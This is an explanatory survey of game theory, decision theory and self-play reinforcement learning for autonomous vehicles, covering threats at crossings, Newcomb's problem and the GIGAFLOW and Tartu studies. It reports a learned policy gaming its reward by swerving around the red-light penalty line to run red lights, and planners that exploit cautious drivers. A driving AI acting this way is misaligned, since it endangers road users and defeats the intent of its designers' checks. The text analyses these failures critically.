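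Planning like this is slow to compute, because the car must predict the driver's best reply to each of its options. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jaime Fisac and colleagues (2018) use a simplified game to plan far ahead and estimate which positions give each driver an advantage. A detailed planner then uses those estimates to choose the car's next few movements. Their method can also allow for people who don't always choose their best option.

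That allowance matters because the leader's advantage depends on the follower noticing the leader's move. Suppose a share $f$ of oncoming drivers don't respond when the car pulls out. Going scores 2(1 − f) − 100f, while waiting scores 0 because the oncoming driver then goes. The car should go only if $f$ is below about 2%. Drivers who are looking at a phone, have the sun in their eyes or expect the car to stop could easily push $f$ above 2%.

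### Assuming a brief lapse

Chiu and colleagues seek a middle course between assuming that other drivers always attack and assuming that they always cooperate. Their car plans as if everyone else will be hostile for the first few seconds and then drive normally. They compare this to defensive driving, in which people guard against others being briefly distracted.

How hard the oncoming driver must brake at the van depends heavily on the length of the lapse. If the driver starts 90 metres away and responds at once, gentle braking of about 1.1 m/s² lets the car finish passing. If the driver holds the same speed for two seconds before responding, the braking needed rises to 2.6 m/s². After four seconds, the driver has only about 6 metres left to stop in, which would take about 14 m/s², harder than ordinary cars can brake. A planner that allowed for a two-second lapse might still pull out when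 the oncoming car is 90 metres away, but one that allowed for four seconds would wait.

In the mathematical version, other drivers' goals change partway through the plan. During the hostile phase, they try to get as close to the car as possible. Afterwards, they care about their lane, their speed and keeping their distance. Only the car is responsible for keeping a minimum separation.

Chiu and colleagues simulated an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road with hostile phases of 0, 2.5 and 5 seconds. With no hostile phase, the car stayed close to its usual line, and its plan assumed the other driver would avoid it. With 5 seconds, the car moved slightly outwards, which made the imagined attacker give up because any collision would have come after the hostile phase ended. In a second scene, with a left-turning vehicle and a pedestrian, the car also drove more defensively as the hostile phase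 grew longer. The program found each plan in less than a second.

These are plans for imagined encounters, and the study reports no collision rates. Its suggestion that designers could use the longest hostile phase that only slightly changes the car's normal plan is also questionable, because the car's caution should depend on how long real drivers look away from the road, not on convenience.

### Learning to negotiate a narrow street

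A driving policy can learn on its own how to respond to different drivers. Christoph Killing and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied two cars meeting on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Neither car has priority, unlike in the van example. Killing told Tech Briefs that the difficulty was getting one car to pull over and the other to go, with nobody to coordinate them.

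At the start of each simulated encounter, the researchers gave each car a cooperativeness value between 0 and 0.5. A car at 0 earned reward only for its own speed, while one at 0.5 earned the same reward whichever car got through first. Running out of time carried a small penalty, so that the cars would not simply wait, and crashing at speed carried a larger one.

Each car knew its own value but not the other's. About four times a second, it chose whether to follow the shared lane, pull over or stop. The network had no memory, so the researchers gave it several recent observations at once. From these it could learn to go when the other car slowed down near the narrow section, because that car was probably going to wait. The researchers trained the cars by self-play, which raises problems of its own.

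With the cooperativeness value that worked best, the best version got both cars through in more than 99% of encounters. The success rate fell with less favourable pairings. Two uncooperative cars both kept going, and two very cooperative ones hesitated. Human passengers might be quite unhappy with some of the manoeuvres, according to Killing.

The cars also never met a human driver, and they couldn't reverse, which is often how people get out of a deadlock on a narrow street. The result shows that a policy can infer from movement alone whether another car will yield, at least when that car learned to drive the same way, but people may give different signals.

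Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, limited reinforcement learning to adjusting how far ahead a conventional planner predicted. The planner still chose the car's path. Adjusting the prediction changes the car's driving style, since a planner that looks further ahead tends to react to a conflict sooner. They tested the design on narrow lanes in simulation and in the real world, and report that it did better than a common alternative. It is easier to check than a fully learned design because engineers can inspect the planner separately.

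### Planners that push people about

A car that models its influence on other drivers may learn to exploit it. In the game, the leader scores 2 because the oncoming driver would rather stop than crash. A car would likewise gain by cutting in front of anyone likely to brake, and it could gain more from more careful drivers. Sankar and Han's adaptive car does this in a mild form by leaving less room for drivers it classifies as cautious, so they lose out by being careful, like the motorcyclist in the helmet.

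Through reinforcement learning, a car can learn to rely on other drivers yielding even if its planner doesn't model its influence on them. If simulated drivers always brake when the car pulls out, the policy will learn to pull out because doing so makes progress and never causes a crash. An explicit model of the other driver at least lets engineers see which responses the car depends on.

A car can't avoid affecting other people on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would allow lane changes only when nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block traffic. Human drivers constantly signal, edge forward and accept small favours. Some of this behaviour is objectionable because the other person has no safe way to refuse. If a car moves towards the centre line but can still move back, an oncoming driver is free not to give way. Once the car is in the opposite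 lane and can't move back in time, that driver has to brake or crash.

One proposed limit is to penalize the car for inconveniencing other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Liting Sun and colleagues, 2018) bases the penalty on the difference between how well the other driver does and how well that driver could have done if the car had behaved differently or had not been there. At the van, the oncoming driver scores 2 if the car waits and 0 if it goes. With a weight of $w$ on that loss, going earns the car $2 - 2w$, so it waits when $w$ is above 1. The drawback is that a car in enough of a hurry will still go despite the penalty.

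A fixed limit on how hard the car may make others brake would be firmer. A limit of 1 m/s² would prevent the car from pulling out when the oncoming driver is 90 metres away. The limit should be the same for everyone, so that the car can't make drivers it has identified as timid brake harder than others.

Neither limit helps if the other driver fails to respond. In that case, the car needs a plan that stays safe under assumptions like those in RSS or IEEE 2846, with parameter values that allow for distraction. It could then use its model of influence only to choose among such plans. At the van, it could signal and edge out while it still had room to return, and cross only after the oncoming driver had clearly slowed to let it through. This would be slower than leading, and would work only while enough drivers were willing to make room for a car they expected to back down.

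## Choosing a policy that others can predict

People learn how automated cars behave from their encounters with them. Suppose oncoming traffic passes the van at a rate of one car every six seconds, and one driver in five slows to let the automated car out. The car then waits about 30 seconds on average. If local drivers learn that it never pushes out, and only one in twenty still makes room, the average wait rises to two minutes, even though the software hasn't changed.

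A driving system that chooses at the act level takes the situation as given and picks the action with the best expected result. At the policy level, it compares whole policies, taking into account how other people would behave if they expected it to follow each one. Leader-follower planners predict how a driver will react to the car's next movement, but they still choose act by act and don't account for what the driver already believes about cars of that kind.

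### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

The clearest case is a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car. Suppose the pedestrian gains 1 point by going first, loses 1,000 if the car hits them, and scores 0 by waiting. If the car fails to yield with probability $q$, stepping out scores

$$(1-q) - 1000q$$

on average, which is negative when $q$ is above 1 in 1,001. Even a tiny chance that the car won't yield should therefore deter the pedestrian, while a car that is certain to yield deters nobody.

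Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, considers how predictable driverless cars could affect cities. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of it at crossings, and they usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car removes that doubt, so in his model, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian yields to a conventional car but not to a self-driving one. Millard-Ball therefore expects driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated similar games and suggested that cities might need new traffic rules.

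The argument applies only when the car has room to brake, as Millard-Ball acknowledges. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 8 metres from 20 mph. Someone who steps out 12 metres ahead is therefore safe from the slower car but in serious danger from the faster one, whatever policy the cars follow.

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated to take advantage of them. Suppose one car in ten has a human driver, 2% of those drivers would fail to stop, and all the cars look alike. The chance that an approaching car won't stop is then 0.2%, about twice the risk needed to deter the pedestrian in the example. The pedestrian would yield to automated cars only because a human might be driving, and would no longer do so once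 automated cars became easy to recognise.

Whether all of this counts as exploitation is also debatable. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing and expects cars to stop is using a right that dangerous drivers had made risky. Millard-Ball treats streets where people walk freely as one outcome that planners might choose. The charge of exploitation is stronger when people make a car stop where it has priority, or when a driver cuts in because the car is sure to brake.

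### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published a puzzle about acts and predictions that philosophers have argued about since. He credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. By the time you choose, the being has already made its prediction and gone.

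If the being is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average and people who take both get $101,000, so maximising expected value favours taking one. But the dominance principle favours taking both, because the money is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more. Nozick reported that people split almost evenly, and he leaned towards taking both.

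The two answers correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act, so it treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. If $s$ stands for a state of the world that the act $a$ cannot influence, and $u$ is utility, they score the act as

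$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad U(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

In 1979 David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two people who each gain by letting the other down, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice is evidence of what the other will do, so the other prisoner takes the place of Newcomb's predictor. With these sums, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 if the probability that both choose alike is above 50.05%, though Lewis, a causal decision theorist, would have taken it.

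Pedestrians at a crossing predict what a car will do before they step into the road. Once someone is in the road, that prediction has already been made, and braking is the best action. But a fleet whose cars sometimes failed to brake would meet fewer people in the road.

The philosophical dispute matters less for a developer than it first appears. The developer chooses the policy before the public forms its expectations, and the policy causes those expectations. A causal decision theorist would therefore also count them as effects of the policy, and would agree that the developer should compare policies.

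### Threats and their replacements

Comparing policies doesn't guarantee a decent one. Suppose the car in the crossing example also gains 1 by going first and loses 1,000 if it hits someone. A car that always yields scores 0, while one that refuses to brake 0.2% of the time deters nearly everyone and scores about 0.97 if 1% of pedestrians step out regardless. In a fleet with ten million such encounters a year, 100,000 people would step out and the cars would deliberately hit 200 of them, many of whom would be children or people who hadn't seen the car.

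Raising the car's crash penalty to 75,000 makes the threat score worse than yielding. But if only one pedestrian in 10,000 stepped out despite the threat, it would again score better. No fixed crash penalty rules out the threat at every level of obedience, so the ban on threatening people has to be a limit on the policy instead of a term in the reward. The threat also works only if people know about it, and no regulator could approve a car whose maker announced that it sometimes chose not to brake.

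*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) presents Sequential Chicken, a model in which two road users approach the same point along paths divided into boxes. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to yield by moving one box or to move two. The model penalizes lost time, and penalizes a collision much more. A program solves the game backwards from the collision point. In the solution, both road users become more likely to yield as they get closer, and each one's probability of yielding per turn approaches one half. The conflict ends when exactly one of them yields, which happens on 18% of turns when each yields with probability 10%, and on 50% of turns when each yields with probability 50%.

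Fox and colleagues conclude that when road users signal their intentions only through their positions, the best behaviour for both includes some chance that neither gives way in time and they collide. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) present that chance as a credible threat that keeps the car moving. In the version of their model where a crash harms one party more than the other, the more vulnerable party yields more often. This is believable as a description of traffic, but adopting it as a design goal would make frail people wait longest.

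The same researchers have looked for a milder deterrent. In a paper on personal space, Camara and Fox (2020) proposed replacing the collision with a small unpleasant experience, such as having a vehicle come uncomfortably close. Another suggestion in this line of research is a small water pistol on the car. A mild penalty has to follow much more often than a severe one, because a penalty worth $L$ points deters the pedestrian only if its probability is above $1/(1+L)$:

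| Penalty for stepping out | Points lost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Serious fright | 10 | 9% |
| Annoyance or short delay | 1 | 50% |

A car that frightened one in ten of the people who stepped into the road would be unpleasant to live near. Driving close to people also leaves less room to avoid them if they stumble.

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied how an automated car could retaliate against drivers who bully it. Game theorists have long known that people who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperative by threatening to punish bad behaviour, but punishing also harms the punisher. Their method looks for the behaviour that punishes the other driver enough while harming the car least. For example, if two ways of holding up a driver who cut in would each cancel the driver's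 gain, the car would use the one that delayed it less. In an experiment with a virtual car, the policy discouraged human participants from bullying the car. On a real street, however, the driver may never meet the same car again, and the delay would also affect everyone behind. A taxi company also has no authority to punish people.

Much of the benefit is available without threats. Where a car has priority, it can keep a steady speed past an adult standing well back from the kerb and still always brake for a person in its path. People who want to cross then have to wait for a gap or step into the road, and most are reluctant to step out. City planners can also help. Millard-Ball's options for them include fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or, alternatively, giving central streets to pedestrians and moving drop-offs to the edge. Under all of these measures,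 the car must still brake for people in its path.

### How people treat driverless vehicles

The evidence that people take advantage of cautious vehicles is suggestive but limited. Camara and Fox cite trials of driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, as showing the drawback of vehicles that always give way. Their later review adds a questionnaire about what people say they would do and Millard-Ball's model of what rational pedestrians would do, but neither is based on observed behaviour. People may also take risks around slow minibuses that they would not take in front of a taxi at 30 mph.

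People's first encounters with a car that appears driverless seem to go quite normally. In a field study published in 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians mostly managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. The study can't show whether the same people would become bolder after a hundred meetings, which is what matters for a policy.

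In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested Sequential Chicken with a real automated vehicle for the first time. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle with one person on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to put a foot on every tile, which slowed them in proportion to the vehicle. The person on board held a switch that cut the power when released.

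People yielded more often as they approached the collision point, much as the model predicts. In the last metre they nearly always yielded, whereas the model predicts that they would do so about half the time. In the best fit, a collision was only as bad for the pedestrian as a 3-second delay, while the vehicle's software used a figure of 100 seconds. At 3 seconds, a pedestrian would accept a one-in-three chance of a collision to avoid a one-second delay. The volunteers were presumably thinking of an awkward near miss, or of a crossing that didn't count, since they knew that nobody would let the vehicle hit them.

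Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this is weak evidence of how assertive people are, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the share towards one half. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show that the model's threats made people more cooperative.

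The three emergency stops may be the most telling result. The volunteers involved had learned that something would always stop the vehicle, and they took advantage of this. All of them said they had been testing the person with the switch on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

### What value-based learners converge to

Whether reinforcement learning discovers the importance of reputation from experience depends on what other road users are responding to.

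Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simple learners on both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Despite the title, their case is a pair of undersea robots that repair leaking oil wells, and they mention cars only as a conceivable use. Two wells leak at once, and the robots can't communicate. Each robot's payoffs are:

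| | Other robot repairs | Other robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

A robot scores 1,000 more by refusing than by repairing, whatever the other robot does. In the Newcomb version, a prediction with accuracy $p$ makes the two robots' choices match with probability $p$. The expected score is −2,000$p$ − 4,000(1 − $p$) for repairing and −3,000$p$ − 1,000(1 − $p$) for refusing, and the two are equal when $p$ is 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, the learners came to repair when accuracy was well above 0.75, refused when it was well below, and chose roughly at random near it.

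Meyer and colleagues also apply the 0.75 figure to the ordinary dilemma, as the chance that the other robot will cooperate. This is a mistake because, if the other robot's choice is independent, refusing gives a higher payoff whatever that chance is. The learners that received individual payoffs did learn to refuse. When each robot instead received the sum of both payoffs, they learned to repair, because a repair improves that sum by 1,000 whatever the other robot does.

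*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) reaches a less encouraging result and opens with an example about cars. Suppose a developer lets a car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful days will probably look better, because they have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips. Once the cars are common and people know they are careful, drivers may cut in more often, making trips much longer and removing part of the safety benefit. In that case, the developer would choose the wrong policy by relying on the daily comparison, even though it was accurate for single days.

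A version of Newcomb's problem shows how learning goes wrong. In driving terms, the car can either hold its place or let people cut in at no risk. The more often the policy chooses to hold, the better other drivers treat the car.

| How often the policy holds its place | Score for holding | Score for giving way | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
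| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, giving way scores 5 more than holding. A value-based learner estimates a score for each action and favours the highest, so it gives way more and more often and ends with an average score of 5 when 10 was available.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given how others behave when they expect that policy. A value-based learner that keeps exploring, and whose estimates become accurate, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Always giving way is the only ratifiable policy in the table, even though it is the worst.

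The undersea robots could learn to cooperate because the prediction matched the action the robot took, so repairing and having a cooperative partner occurred together in the data. In the table, people respond to the policy as a whole, so a single departure from it doesn't change how they respond. Real traffic contains both effects. If an oncoming driver slows when the car edges forward, the learner can learn the connection. If drivers slow because of what they have heard about the fleet, the learner can't detect this from any single drive, and a simulator whose drivers forget every encounter omits the effect.

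Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose a fleet has two equally good detours round a closed road, and each gets congested if most of the cars take it. The best policy splits the cars evenly, but a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this. It sends almost every car down one detour, then switches when the other becomes faster. Bell and colleagues show the same failure in a puzzle about a man who flees from Death to the city where Death expects him.

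Their proofs cover simple value-based methods and leave other kinds of reinforcement learning to later work. They also expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, since most of what a car meets responds to its actions alone. One remedy they mention is to train a system to predict the score of a whole policy instead of each action. For a fleet, that would mean keeping one driving style in a city until residents got used to it.

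How an overseer assigns scores can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer who judges the expected value of each action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) take up the problem from Bell and colleagues in a workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent compares policies directly, and when it can't assign probabilities to the possible environments, it picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In a Newcomb problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, it correctly takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had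 nothing to learn, whereas a developer doesn't know how accurately the public predicts its cars or how strongly people react.

Planning for the worst case can also make a car too cautious, so it might wait behind the van for a very long time. In a separate test where the more rewarding option was usually a trap, the agent met catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a learner that wrongly assumed traps were rare. But when traps were rare, the agent's typical loss relative to the best policy was about 100 times that of an ordinary learner.

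### Cars that run the same policy

When two cars from the same fleet meet, each can predict the other almost perfectly. Suppose they reach a merge at the same time, and each can either make room or push in. A car scores 3 if it pushes in and the other makes room, 2 if both make room, 1 if both push in, and 0 if it makes room and the other pushes in. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a car takes the other's behaviour as fixed, pushing in always scores 1 more than making room.

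The company chooses for all its cars at once. Let $s$ be the share of encounters in which the other car belongs to the same fleet, and suppose that outsiders make room with probability $c$ whatever the fleet does. The average scores are

$$\text{make room: } 2s + (1-s)\,2c \qquad \text{push in: } s + (1-s)(1+2c)$$

The difference is $2s - 1$, so the behaviour of outsiders cancels out. A completely self-interested fleet does better by making room once more than half of its encounters are with its own cars. A company with a tenth of a city's traffic wouldn't normally reach that level, although its cars might at an airport or a station, where taxis gather.

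Ordinary self-play misses this benefit, even though every simulated car runs the same network. Suppose the current policy makes room with probability $x$. A car that makes room scores $2x$ on average, and one that pushes in scores $1 + 2x$. Each car's reward therefore teaches the network to push in more often, because the calculation treats the other copies as part of the environment. But the update changes all the copies together, and the average score of the whole policy is

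$$x(2x) + (1-x)(1+2x) = 1 + x$$

which falls from 2 to 1 as the cars learn to push in. Bell and colleagues state the general result: against copies of itself, a policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, and here the only equilibrium is for everyone to push in.

A developer can fix this by training on the summed score, as with the undersea robots, or by scoring whole policies. With either method, the developer needs to choose carefully whose scores to include. If the cars can recognise one another, a fleet trained only on its own cars' scores does best by making room for its own cars and pushing in on everyone else. If half the encounters are within the fleet and outsiders make room half the time, that policy scores 2, while always making room and always pushing in each score 1.5. Rewarding cooperation within a fleet could therefore produce taxis that let each other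 through while other drivers wait. A regulator could test for this by disguising one of the company's own cars as an outsider.

The philosophers' disagreement also applies to cars from different companies. Two developers that train similar networks on similar data may get similar policies, although neither controls the other. An evidential decision theorist at one company could treat a decision to make room as evidence that the rival will decide the same way. A causal decision theorist would call that wishful thinking. Neither should rely on this similarity when the companies could agree on a rule or a regulator could impose one.

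### Mandatory ethics settings

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory "ethics setting", which would determine how a car weighs its occupants' safety against other people's. Letting owners choose their own setting could make the roads more dangerous for all of them, even though it would accommodate their disagreements about ethics. If each owner prefers a car that puts its occupants first, and fears being the only one without such a car, everyone chooses that setting and everyone is less safe. A mandatory setting that minimises harm to everyone would then be in each owner's own interest, even if no owner is altruistic.

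The fleet calculation supports their reasoning. A private owner controls one car, so $s$ is close to zero and the selfish setting is better for the owner. Even if all traffic were automated and four companies shared it equally, $s$ would be about a quarter, and each company would still gain by having its cars push in. Millard-Ball gives the example of a car that creeps round the block while it waits for its owner after the Super Bowl. One such car is a nuisance, but if all 70,000 spectators' cars did it, the streets would lock up.

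Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor argued the opposite in the same year. They proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could set to altruistic, impartial or egoistic, so that they keep the moral decision human drivers make now. This respects the passenger's conscience, but the risks of the egoistic setting fall mostly on people who had no say in it.

A more practical objection comes from surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers no matter how many others were harmed. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring cars to sacrifice passengers, and said they would be less willing to buy such a car. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, a mandate that deters buyers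 could cause more deaths than it prevents. However, the surveys asked about rare crash dilemmas, and people might object less to a rule about following distances.

Owners may also be less selfish than the argument assumes, which would make the dilemma milder. The dilemma also covers only car owners. They could agree on a setting that suited all of them and put pedestrians at risk, so a fair rule has to represent people who will never choose a setting. People can also learn and exploit a uniform rule more easily than a mixture of private choices, which is a reason to decide in advance how cars should respond when people abuse it.

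Most of Gogoll and Müller's argument still holds if the law sets minimum requirements instead of one complete setting. The law could limit how much risk and hard braking a car imposes on others, and forbid cars to favour their own fleet, while leaving comfort and route to the passenger. A passenger in a hurry behind the van could then ask the car to turn round and take another street, but couldn't ask it to pull out in front of an oncoming driver.

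## Training against copies of the system without losing human conventions

After choosing what the car should optimise, a developer still has to decide how to control the other vehicles during training. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and hand-written driver models are usually too simple. In self-play, copies of the policy drive every car in the scene, so the surrounding traffic reacts and improves as the policy does, but it may not behave like human drivers.

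### How self-play works

Training starts with a network that acts almost at random. The simulator places dozens of cars on a map and gives each one a destination. The network picks an action for each car based on what that car observes around it. The simulator then moves all the cars forward a fraction of a second and scores each one separately. After many steps, a learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected, and less likely if they led to worse ones. The updated network then drives all the cars again.

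At first the cars crash constantly, and the network learns to steer and brake. Once most cars can stay on the road, the remaining crashes happen at merges and junctions, so the network learns mainly from those. Traffic gets harder without anyone designing a series of lessons. The experience also takes little computing power to generate. Cornelisse and colleagues simulated 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

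Cornelisse and colleagues note that self-play is enough to produce strong play against any opponent in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Drivers also have to coordinate, which they do through conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate that a population has settled on, such as driving on the left.

The earlier game at the van, which scores 2 for going alone, 0 for yielding, −100 for a crash and −1 if both wait, has two possible conventions. People expect the oncoming driver to go first, but a population could settle on the reverse, with the driver in the blocked lane going first. If a car is in each position half the time, its average scores are:

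| | Others let the oncoming driver go first | Others let the blocked driver go first |
|---|---|---|
| Car lets the oncoming driver go first | 1 | −50.5 |
| Car lets the blocked driver go first | −50.5 | 1 |

Either convention earns the same return when everyone follows it, so the reward doesn't favour the human one. A car that learned the other convention would drive well among its copies but crash when it shared the road with people.

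Chance can decide which convention emerges. Early in training, cars often crash when they go, so cars in both positions learn to wait. Once cars in one position wait more than about 97% of the time, cars in the other position gain by going. If the network happens to try this with blocked cars first, they start to take priority, and oncoming cars learn to keep waiting.

### GIGAFLOW and its random drivers

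*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale self-play training without any human driving data. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team puts the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run.

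One network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. They earn reward for reaching their goals and for staying centred in and aligned with their lanes. They lose reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration or jerk.

GIGAFLOW also uses reward conditioning, in which the simulator gives each agent random weights for these reward terms and supplies them to the network as an input. The network learns to drive cautiously under some weights and to run red lights under others, and a few agents drive against the traffic. Each agent receives only its own weights, so it has to learn to drive among others whose weights it can't observe. After training, a developer can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

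The finished policy beat specialised systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. Sisask and colleagues, who later tried to reproduce the work, list the policy's scores on three sets of CARLA routes as 93, 99 and 92. On Waymax, which recreates recorded Waymo scenes with simulated traffic, it scored 99.16% by the team's own formula. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07% by the same formula, so the benchmark can barely distinguish good drivers from excellent ones.

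The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues inspected all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the rest, either the simulated traffic did something the car could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian.

In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or about 17.5 years of driving. For comparison, the paper gives about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But the other road users were copies of the policy, all with weights that put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances used in training. A test like this can't detect conflicting conventions, because all the road users in it learned the same ones.

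### What the Tartu replication found

Sisask and colleagues trained networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The one they examined most closely had the equivalent of 57 years of experience and scored only 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes. These results are weak evidence about what GIGAFLOW can do at full scale, but the team inspected the failures in unusual detail.

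Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations. About 84% seem to have occurred because the training simulator and CARLA differ on when a car has entered the junction. The other 16% came from a loophole in the penalty. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalizes the car for touching it. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the end of the line and drive through on red. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

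They also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to respond to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team had left out a penalty for passing stop signs because their map doesn't distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu. Most of the violations resemble the rolling stops that led to Tesla's recall.

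A new reward term could fix both of those problems. The clearest sign of a convention that people don't use came from 63 tests in which two copies met at a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line on a side road. The team timed them to collide if neither slowed down. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test. The copies were evidently using something else, perhaps their positions and speeds, to decide who went first. This worked between copies, but a person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

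The policy learned some human driving rules but followed others inconsistently. In 127 of 128 tests, the car moved into the correct lane before turning. At crosswalks, it stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of tests, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front in 15%. Driving close behind a pedestrian avoids a collision just as stopping does, so the reward gave the policy little reason to stop.

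Something like the van case occurred on the CARLA routes. The car sometimes tried to pass the vehicle ahead while another was approaching in the opposite direction. The car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the other's way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

### More training against the same drivers

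Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in 1,000 highly interactive scenes and changed who drove the other vehicles. One kind of traffic used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one in front. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Formula-driven traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
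| Rule-based | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Trained by imitation | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

The self-trained planner scored 35% lower when it drove among replayed human drivers instead of self-play agents. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners, learning habits that work only with them. The scores alone are weak support for this, because the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, scored 29% lower in the same comparison. Self-play traffic may be easier for both planners to drive in.

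The collision rates are stronger evidence. The researchers tested self-trained planners at intervals over up to 100 billion training steps. The planner with a simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. In formula-driven traffic, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily with more training. The gap between the two settings was even wider for a planner whose reward included comfort and lane-keeping terms.

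More training of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least up to that point. GIGAFLOW, which the benchmark did not test, trained for ten times as many steps, with random weights, and some of its hardest skills appeared only late in training. For example, its cars became reliable at merging three streams of traffic into one between 100 billion and a trillion steps.

Training on more varied scenes helps. Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies on 200 difficult scenes in which the other road users repeated recorded human movements. A policy trained by self-play in only 10 scenes caused a collision in 46.2% of these tests. The collision rate fell to 7.6% with 1,000 training scenes and to 4.1% with 10,000, but 50,000 scenes brought no further improvement.

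### What random weights change

Randomising the reward weights produces different kinds of drivers. In the Tartu simulations, 49% of collisions involved at least one car whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has only a limited ability to avoid a careless one.

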